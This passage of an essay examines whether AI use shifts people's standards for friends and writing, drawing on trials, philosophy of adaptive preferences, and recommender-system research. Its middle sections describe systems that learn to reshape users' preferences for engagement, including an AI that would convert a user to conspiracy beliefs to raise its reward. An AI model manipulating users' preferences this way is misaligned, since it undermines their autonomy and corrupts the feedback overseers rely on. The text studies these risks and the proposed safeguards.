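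The team's short experiments show that such beliefs can change within minutes. In two of them, 944 people described a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. People who talked to the AI rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. They also found it 0.52 points less judgmental than expected. Among those who had preferred a human, talking to the AI raised beliefs about its support to the level that people who preferred the AI had held from the start.

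Afterward, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. The group sizes, which show what people had chosen before the conversation, suggest an explanation other than five minutes with an AI drawing people toward it.

| Partner for the conversation | Chose AI before | Chose AI for next time | Change in points |
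|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 |
| Another participant | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 |

Most of the difference came from people who had talked to a human and now wanted to do so again. They had found the stranger 1.23 points less judgmental than they had feared, though no more supportive than they had expected. The wording of the question had changed slightly, from "another participant" to "a human stranger", so the before-and-after changes are less certain than the difference between the groups. Still, the most likely explanation is that the conversation corrected people's fear of being judged, which made them more willing to choose a human again.

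In the AI group, a large improvement in beliefs about AI came with only a small overall change in choices, so better beliefs don't automatically lead people to choose AI more often. In the 28-day trial, about 71 percent of participants had never used a companion chatbot and so had the most to learn about this kind of conversation. Better beliefs are still a plausible explanation for the shift in that trial, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it.

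The short experiments also show a problem with using ratings to study standards. People rated the AI above human partners only if they had chosen AI beforehand, even though an automated analysis found the AI equally empathetic toward those who hadn't. So people can rate replies of the same quality differently depending on whom they wanted to talk to. If, over a year, someone comes to prefer talking to AI, her ratings of its replies may rise for that reason alone.

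The human partners were strangers, and they wrote about 15 words per message while the AI wrote 57. We can infer little from this comparison about talking to an old friend who knows the whole story. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that they measured what people said they would do, not whom they actually turned to.

### What the same trial found about loneliness

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, examined other outcomes of the 28-day trial, including loneliness, contact with real people and emotional dependence on the chatbot. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes, and lonely people may have had more reason to continue.

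That first version also reported some differences between the assigned conditions, such as slightly more loneliness among participants assigned personal topics. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, found no significant effect of the conditions on loneliness, social contact, dependence or problematic use, but the pattern for heavier users remained.

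The personal conversations changed whom people said they would choose, but had no detectable effect on how lonely they felt or how much they saw others. This is some evidence against a large rise in what people expect of their friends, because people who start to want more from friends who stay the same should become lonelier. But the chatbot's company could have hidden such an increase in loneliness. Also, with about 327 people in each topic group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more.

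The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how a month of using ChatGPT affected participants' loneliness overall. Guingrich and Graziano included such a group in their 21-day study of a companion chatbot and found no significant effect on social health or relationships. In the experiment where people gave up AI for two weeks, loneliness fell slightly, but the participants had used AI mostly for work.

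### Measures that would decide between the readings

Both teams could have learned much more by having participants listen, at every wave, to the same recordings of five friends replying to someone with a problem. One friend would be distracted, another would misunderstand at first and then ask a good question, and another would understand at once. Participants would rate how well each friend understood and say whether they would take a problem of their own to that person. The researchers would arrange some of these conversations, so the answers would have consequences.

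The researchers also record some of the participants' real conversations with friends, with the participants' consent. Outside listeners, who don't know which AI anyone used or when the conversation took place, rate those recordings. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone is correct.

| Explanation | Ratings of the fixed recordings | Willingness to confide in the recorded friends | Outside ratings of real conversations |
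|---|---|---|---|
| The bar for people has risen | Fall | Falls | Stay the same |
| People use the scale differently | Fall | Stays the same | Stay the same |
| Conversations with friends have got worse | Stay the same | Stays the same | Fall |
| People think better of AI | Stay the same | Stays the same | Stay the same |

Participants should judge the recordings in a separate session, as with fixed messages. The method works only if they judge recorded friends the same way they judge their own friends.

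A practice period would help with the question of beliefs. Five minutes with an AI raised people's opinion of its support by about a point, so everyone could have several personal conversations with it before the first survey. The researchers would then randomly assign people to continue or stop. If the shift toward AI still appeared among those who continued, their initial pleasant surprise couldn't explain it. Beliefs about the AI could keep improving, so the researchers should also ask in each survey how likely the AI and a particular friend would be to understand a given problem.

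A group without AI should answer every survey and judge every recording. Each group would need about 393 people at the end of the study for a simple comparison to detect a difference as small as the one in satisfaction. Testing everyone under the same conditions several weeks after the last session would show whether any change had outlasted the conversations.

Researchers could also vary how strongly the AI behaves like a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues did this in longitudinal randomized trials with 3,532 people (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They used steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait, in this case how much the AI seeks a relationship with the user. If stronger steering led people to judge the same recorded friends more harshly, and the difference persisted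 after they stopped using the AI, that would be good reason to think their standard for people had changed.

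## Judging whether a detected change is a harm

If a well-run trial found that a year of drafting with AI lowered the weight people give to personal voice from 0.60 to 0.46, that change might not be harmful. A demanding writing teacher might have the same effect on students who used to mistake rambling for personal voice. Friends also change one another's standards, and few people regret it.

People who are asked whether a change has left them worse off will answer by the standards they have now. A woman who would have been sorry a year ago to lose her taste for her friend's rambling letters now finds them tiresome and doesn't feel that she has lost anything.

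### Old and new selves

The philosopher L. A. Paul made this difficulty well known through her work on transformative experience. *Transformative Experience*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains that some experiences, such as tasting durian for the first time, teach a person what something is like and how she values it. Others also change her core preferences and priorities. The usual example is becoming a parent, because nobody else can tell a person what it will be like to be her afterward.

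*Expanding transformative experience* (2019) argues that many such changes build up gradually. A year of AI-drafted letters probably doesn't change a person deeply enough to count as transformative, but a year of confiding in a chatbot might.

Policymakers face a version of this problem when they use nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if it leaves the people it affects better off, "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that this test gives no unique answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with whichever choice they made. So even if every participant in the trial approved of their new taste in letters, they could still have been harmed.

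In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) shows that asking people both before and after a change isn't enough either. He imagines someone deciding whether to adopt a child, and assigns numbers to how much that person values life with and without the child.

| | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |

This person prefers parenthood at both times, but would place very little value on their life after adopting. Pettigrew solves this by treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves and averaging their values. If the present self counts three times as much as the future one, parenthood scores (0.75 × 128) + (0.25 × 12) = 99. Remaining child-free scores 120, because the person's values would then stay the same. A nudge toward adoption would therefore be wrong.

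We can apply the same calculation to letters. Suppose the woman values a year of writing personal letters at 12 and a year of sending polished ones at 8, but would value the polished year at 14 once she was used to it. With Pettigrew's weights, the polished year scores (0.75 × 8) + (0.25 × 14) = 9.5, which is less than 12. An email service that nudged her toward polished letters would fail his test, although she would be pleased with the result.

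The test has two weaknesses here. Pettigrew acknowledges that the weights people give to their other selves are hard to discover, and that many people have never settled on any. The woman's verdict would reverse if she gave her present self less than a third of the weight. The test also works only if numbers from different years mean the same thing, and recalibration may change what they mean. If her later self merely gives high numbers more freely, she will seem to have gained more from the change than she did.

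At the first wave of a study, researchers can ask people which changes in their own taste they would welcome and which they would regret. The answers don't settle whether a later change is a harm, but without them researchers would have only the views people hold after the change.

### Wanting what one can get

People may also approve of their situation because they have stopped wanting what they can't have. The philosopher Jon Elster described this in 1983 in a chapter called *Sour grapes* (reissued in 2016). In the fable of that name, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. His indifference doesn't justify keeping them from him, since he thinks they are sour only because he believes he can't have them. But if we judge outcomes by how well they satisfy people's wants, he loses nothing by going without the grapes.

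Elster calls wants of this kind adaptive preferences. He argues that if people's wants adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so satisfying wants would be useless as a guide to what to do.

A man whose friends have moved away could end up like the fox if he decides that friends were never much use and that a chatbot is better company. The woman's case is less clear, because the AI tool has given her an extra option and she can still write her own letters.

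Adapting isn't always bad. Seriously ill patients who adjust and find life as good as before don't seem to be harmed by adjusting. Elster himself approves of deliberately adjusting one's wants to fit one's circumstances, which he calls character planning.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that Elster never clearly distinguishes adaptive preferences from deliberate character planning. Adaptation can't be set apart by being unconscious, because people also come to want food and sleep without deciding to. A person's approval of her own wants isn't enough either, because a woman brought up to obey her husband may wish that she didn't mind washing his dishes, and her upbringing may have produced that wish too.

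Colburn argues that a preference threatens autonomy when its explanation would no longer hold if the person knew it. In one of his examples, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. Once they learn about the frames, they must either find another reason to want ice cream or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving.

By this test, an unnoticed change doesn't necessarily threaten people's autonomy. The woman doesn't know that a year of polished prose has changed her taste, but she could find out and still keep her new taste. Researchers could tell participants what they found, then check whether they keep the new standard and can give reasons for it.

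However, the test misses influences that work without being hidden. The students in Levari's study still shifted their idea of blue after the researchers had told them that blue dots would become rare. That influence apparently doesn't need to be hidden, which makes it harder to resist. Colburn treats freedom from hidden influence as necessary for deciding independently, but leaves open whether it is sufficient.

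### How the change came about

Colburn's account is one of several that judge a change by the process that produced it, not by the resulting standard. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* applies this idea to AI. It argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

A change is plausibly more legitimate the more the person directs it and can slow, stop or reverse it. By this measure, a change in taste is more legitimate when someone takes a writing course to learn to value clarity than when her email service quietly rewards her for accepting its drafts. Someone who chose a tool to save time and acquired a new taste as a side effect falls in between.

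This approach avoids having to decide whether voice matters more than clarity, but it has limits. Children don't direct their own upbringing, and few adults could have steered how a good friend changed them. A fair process can also end badly, as when a man deliberately trains himself to need no one and is miserable. A measure of process should therefore supplement, not replace, an assessment of how people's lives are going.

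Judging whether a detected change is a harm requires facts that ratings can't supply. Researchers need to record who chose the exposure, what people knew about its effects, and whether the company had trained the AI to produce them. A common-condition test adds evidence on whether the change wears off after the exposure ends.

### Penalizing departures from a baseline

Engineers have tried defining a few safe changes so that they don't have to define a bad one. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that choose which items to show people. A system trained to maximize long-term engagement has an incentive to change its users' preferences, because some are easier to satisfy than others.

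Their method starts with records of the items a system showed and the ones people picked. These records don't include preferences, so the researchers assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices. They then train a neural network to estimate each person's preferences at the next step, adjusting it until the estimates and the rule together predict the choices people made.

One way to forecast the effect of a new recommender is to let it pick the next items, simulate the person's choice, add that choice to the history and estimate the person's preferences again. Repeating this many times gives a range of paths those preferences might take.

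They then compare these paths with two baselines. One is the person's initial preferences. The other is what they call natural preference shifts, meaning the path that preferences would take if the recommender showed items at random. The new training target adds up three scores for the items a person picks:

target = value by current preferences + value by initial preferences + value by natural preferences

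A system that makes people love things they would otherwise have disliked scores well on the first part and badly on the other two. The table shows the results when the researchers trained and scored each system with full knowledge of how its users' preferences change.

| System | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
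| Plans over a long period | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans over a long period, with the new target | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

With the new target, engagement was about 30 percent lower than with the long-planning system, but people picked items they would also have valued without the system's influence.

Carroll and colleagues had to simulate all of these users because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences to check an estimate. They used an economic theory's rules for how preferences change, and designed the simulation so that manipulation would be advantageous.

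In a more realistic test, the method had to learn the users' behavior from 7,500 short histories. It still ranked the systems correctly, but it overestimated the manipulative one's total score, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. Real people would probably be harder to model. A company could also use the same forecasts to find the most effective way of changing its users instead of protecting them.

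### Who chooses the baseline

Carroll and colleagues leave the choice of baseline to the system's designers and admit that their own baselines are crude. A baseline of random items is not neutral, because it reflects whatever people and companies have published, which now includes a lot of AI text.

For letters, the choice of baseline could decide the verdict. In the earlier example of a common-condition test, the weight that yearlong AI users gave to voice ended 0.14 below where it started and 0.13 below that of people who wrote unaided. But a company could compare its customers with users of a rival's AI, whose weight might have fallen just as far, and report no departure. Because companies have a stake in the answer, someone else should choose the baseline before the results are in.

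Carroll returned to the problem with other colleagues in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their model gives a person a different reward function, or way of scoring what the AI does, for each state of mind, and the AI's actions can change that state. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want to if he came to believe them. Showing him the first one scores -100 by his original preferences, and showing him each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. An AI that maximizes the total score, judging each moment by the preferences Bob has then, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

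Scoring by Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but if he already believes the theories when training begins, the AI will keep him believing them. Scoring by the preferences he would have developed without the AI gives up the possibility that the AI could help him develop better ones. The researchers compared eight such objectives and found that each either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical. Their most careful proposal allows influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI. Under that rule, the AI isn't allowed to take any action in Bob's case.

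More recent work looks for limits instead of an ideal objective. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that developers should regulate how AI systems influence people's preferences over time. A July 2026 version adds a budget that limits how far preferences may move from a baseline, both in a single step and in total. The limit on the total matters more for slow changes. If the weight of voice may fall by at most 0.02 a month and 0.08 a year, a steady fall of 0.01 a month stays within the monthly limit but reaches the yearly limit in eight months.

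Someone still has to choose the budget and the baseline. A fixed baseline has its own risk. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems tied closely to people's past preferences fit them less and less well as the world changes.

### What users say they gain

Many users don't see every departure from a baseline as a loss, though discussions of baselines can make it look like one. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. They collected video diaries from the users and interviewed them at home and at work.

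Participants often said AI had made them more able to shape their own lives. A woman in Singapore credited it with advancing her career faster and raising her pay, and said colleagues had noticed her speaking differently and thinking more broadly. A business owner kept using her chatbot even after it failed to deliver an investor presentation ten hours before the meeting, because she felt it had helped her leave a religious cult.

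If the first woman's standard for a good email has changed, she would call that learning. Her view deserves weight because she knows what she wanted from the tool and what she did with it.

Other participants were less sure. One man worried about his mental agility when he noticed himself turning to a chatbot for a simple sum. Another participant, Lila, got stuck revising work emails over and over because she believed ChatGPT's writing was much better than anything she could do. She may be judging her own writing by a standard it can't meet, though she said she had doubted herself long before she used AI.

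Beacock and colleagues suggest that when people feel more capable, some of the gains may be illusory, or may come with the loss of skills they will need later. Their study can't settle this, because it recorded people's own accounts and didn't test their abilities. It also recruited people who use AI every day, so it missed anyone who had tried it and given up. Google's Jigsaw unit funded the research, and several of the researchers work for Google.

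A panel study could help judge whether a change is harmful by measuring three things at each wave: how capable people feel, how well they write unaided, and how they judge a fixed set of letters. Someone who feels more capable and writes better unaided has probably gained something, even if her taste has changed. If she feels more capable but writes worse unaided, and no longer notices the difference, there is much more reason to call the change a harm.

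### Raters whose standards have moved

A shift in standards also creates a problem for AI developers. Many train their models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the AI is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. If the raters' standards have moved toward AI output, their approval shows only that the output meets a standard it helped to create.

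In the earlier example of the woman's two letters, halving the weight she gave to voice raised the chance that she preferred the impersonal letter from 23 to 92 percent. A developer who saw only these percentages might report that the impersonal style had greatly improved, though neither letter had changed. Training on her new choices would then produce more impersonal prose for her and others to get used to.

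More raters would not help if they had all been reading the same kind of text. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that working conditions can push many raters in the same direction at once, so a large group provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. Fresh feedback may not help either. In the example of Bob, once the AI has changed his preferences, he will sincerely ask for more of the same.

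There is a plausible risk that exposure to AI output moves raters' standards toward it, but nobody has shown that this has happened. Voters on Chatbot Arena became harder to please, which at least doesn't suggest that they were growing more content with whatever AI produces.

Developers know that ratings can be unstable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists changes in raters' labels over time as a common source of error and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in one dataset received ratings across the entire scale, and suggests having people rate items twice to find the unreliable ones.

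These checks work only if the reference answers stay the same. If a company's experts use AI too and rewrite the calibration answers every year, raters can agree with them perfectly while both groups' standards drift. Developers should keep some old answers, with their original judgments, as anchor items. They should also check outcomes that don't depend on taste, such as whether readers of an explanation can afterward solve the problem it explains.

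### Duties toward participants

Measuring standards that people can't report requires some concealment, but participants can't properly consent to a study whose purpose they don't know. A reasonable compromise is to tell them at the start what they will do, what data the researchers will collect and what the risks are. They should also be told then that the researchers will explain part of the purpose only at the end, and they should be able to withdraw their data after that explanation.

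*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda* (2026) is a useful model for timing disclosure. Participants gave informed consent and chatted with an AI companion for a month. The researchers then revealed how the system worked in stages during an interview, so they could learn how people saw the chatbot before and after finding out.

Logs need particular care because letters and chats also contain the secrets of people who never agreed to take part, such as the friend who wrote the rambling letter. Where possible, software on the participant's own device should extract what the study needs, such as the share of a draft that she kept, and delete the text. Beacock and colleagues replaced names with pseudonyms when they collected the data and used a second set in print. Companies that already hold years of conversations should ask their customers for separate permission before using them to study whether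 the customers' standards have changed.

Measuring a change and telling people about it can both do harm. Asking people about their preferences helps to form those preferences, as Kanwal and Tran point out. The writers who learned that they had preferred AI excerpts lost confidence in their judgment. Researchers should warn people that the results may be unwelcome and save the explanation until after the last measurement, unless they see signs of serious harm before then.

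Researchers should be careful about what they tell each participant. A panel measures a group's average change far better than any one member's, so if a participant asks whether AI has changed her own taste, a confident answer could easily be wrong.
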